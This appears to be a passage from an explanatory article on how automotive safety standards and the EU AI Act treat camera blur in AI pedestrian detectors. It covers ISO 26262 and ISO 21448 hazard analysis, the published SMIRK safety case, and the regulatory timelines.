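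Blur can fall under either of two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A loose lens that puts the camera outside its specification is a fault. If the camera is within its tolerance and the detector still misses a pedestrian, ISO 21448 applies.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Hazards with low combined ratings are labelled "QM", for quality management, and need no special safety measures. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn that engineers often treat QM parts as harmless. They argue that QM-rated AI perception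 still needs a full analysis under ISO 21448 if someone could get hurt and the driver couldn't always prevent it. This applies well to a blurred camera, because a supervising driver can't normally see that the lens is out of focus.

Under ISO 21448, the developer also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. A common principle is that the new system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. The developer then turns this principle into targets for particular situations. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of no more than one unwanted event per million kilometres. By the formula above, showing this with 95 percent confidence requires 3 million kilometres without an event. The result would provide little evidence about blur unless the cars had driven much of that distance with blurred images.

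Under ISO/PAS 8800, which adds guidance for AI, developers should link each safety requirement to the data the network needs, test the network alone and in the vehicle, watch for new risks after release, and approve the system again after any change. For blur, the link to the data is probably the most useful part. If the safety case claims that the detector tolerates a 3-pixel defocus disk, developers should be able to identify the training and test images with that blur.

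The Qualcomm paper also shows that blur can easily be dropped from a requirement. Its example is software that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. An early version of one requirement limits the loss of accuracy to less than 1 percent with "blurred or noisy camera frames". In the final list of requirements, the same item mentions only "moderate camera noise", so a tester working from that list would have no reason to test blur. Even the early version doesn't specify the type or width of blur, so two testers could both follow it correctly and reach opposite results.

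The same list requires the software to check every ten minutes whether the camera's calibration has shifted by more than 2 pixels. This detects misalignment, but a correctly aligned camera can still be out of focus. A safety case needs a similar check for sharpness.

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes the safety case the main requirement. It lists topics that the argument has to address, including sensor degradation, but sets no miss rate or number of test kilometres. Under the standard, the developer should also keep comparing the argument with what happens on the road. For example, if the case assumes that lenses stay within 20 micrometres of perfect focus for ten years, the developer should be measuring the lenses of older cars.

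The IEEE's automotive image-quality standard, long known as P2020, defines how to measure a camera's sharpness, noise, flicker and other properties, so that a carmaker and its supplier can compare results. These measurements support the part of the safety case about how much blur the camera produces. They can't show that the detector copes with that blur, because cameras with clearly different MTF curves can give the same detection results, as earlier sections explained.

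### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. The researchers also released the system's software. A simulated radar first detects an object ahead. A YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a separate network checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if both checks succeed.

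One of SMIRK's requirements limits repeated misses, which suits braking much better than a target for average precision. In 99 percent of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame. If misses were independent, a detector could meet this requirement with a miss rate of up to about 3.3 percent per frame.

A detector could still pass despite failing under lasting blur. If fewer than 1 percent of the sequences were blurred, it could miss every pedestrian in them, as long as it performed almost perfectly in the rest. The simplest remedy is to apply the same requirement separately to blurred sequences.

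SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is mainly there to stop the car from braking for things that aren't pedestrians. If it rejected a blurred image, the car wouldn't brake, even if the detector had found the person. That may be acceptable when an attentive driver is in charge, but a driverless car would have to slow down instead.

The SMIRK case covers a deliberately narrow set of simulated conditions and is presented as a demonstration. A developer using the same argument for a real car would have to add evidence about the actual lens, its production tolerance and its aging.

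### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't specify a blur width or a miss rate, so a developer would have to justify its choice of both.

The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in certain regulated products. The list includes safety components used to manage road traffic, so a roadside camera that detects pedestrians and holds the traffic lights for them could fall under the earlier date.

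The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to a pedestrian detector inside a car, because cars need approval under the EU's vehicle rules before they go on sale. The European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's robustness requirement could therefore apply directly to a detector mounted on a lamp post but not to the same detector in a car, even though it has the same weakness to blur in both places.
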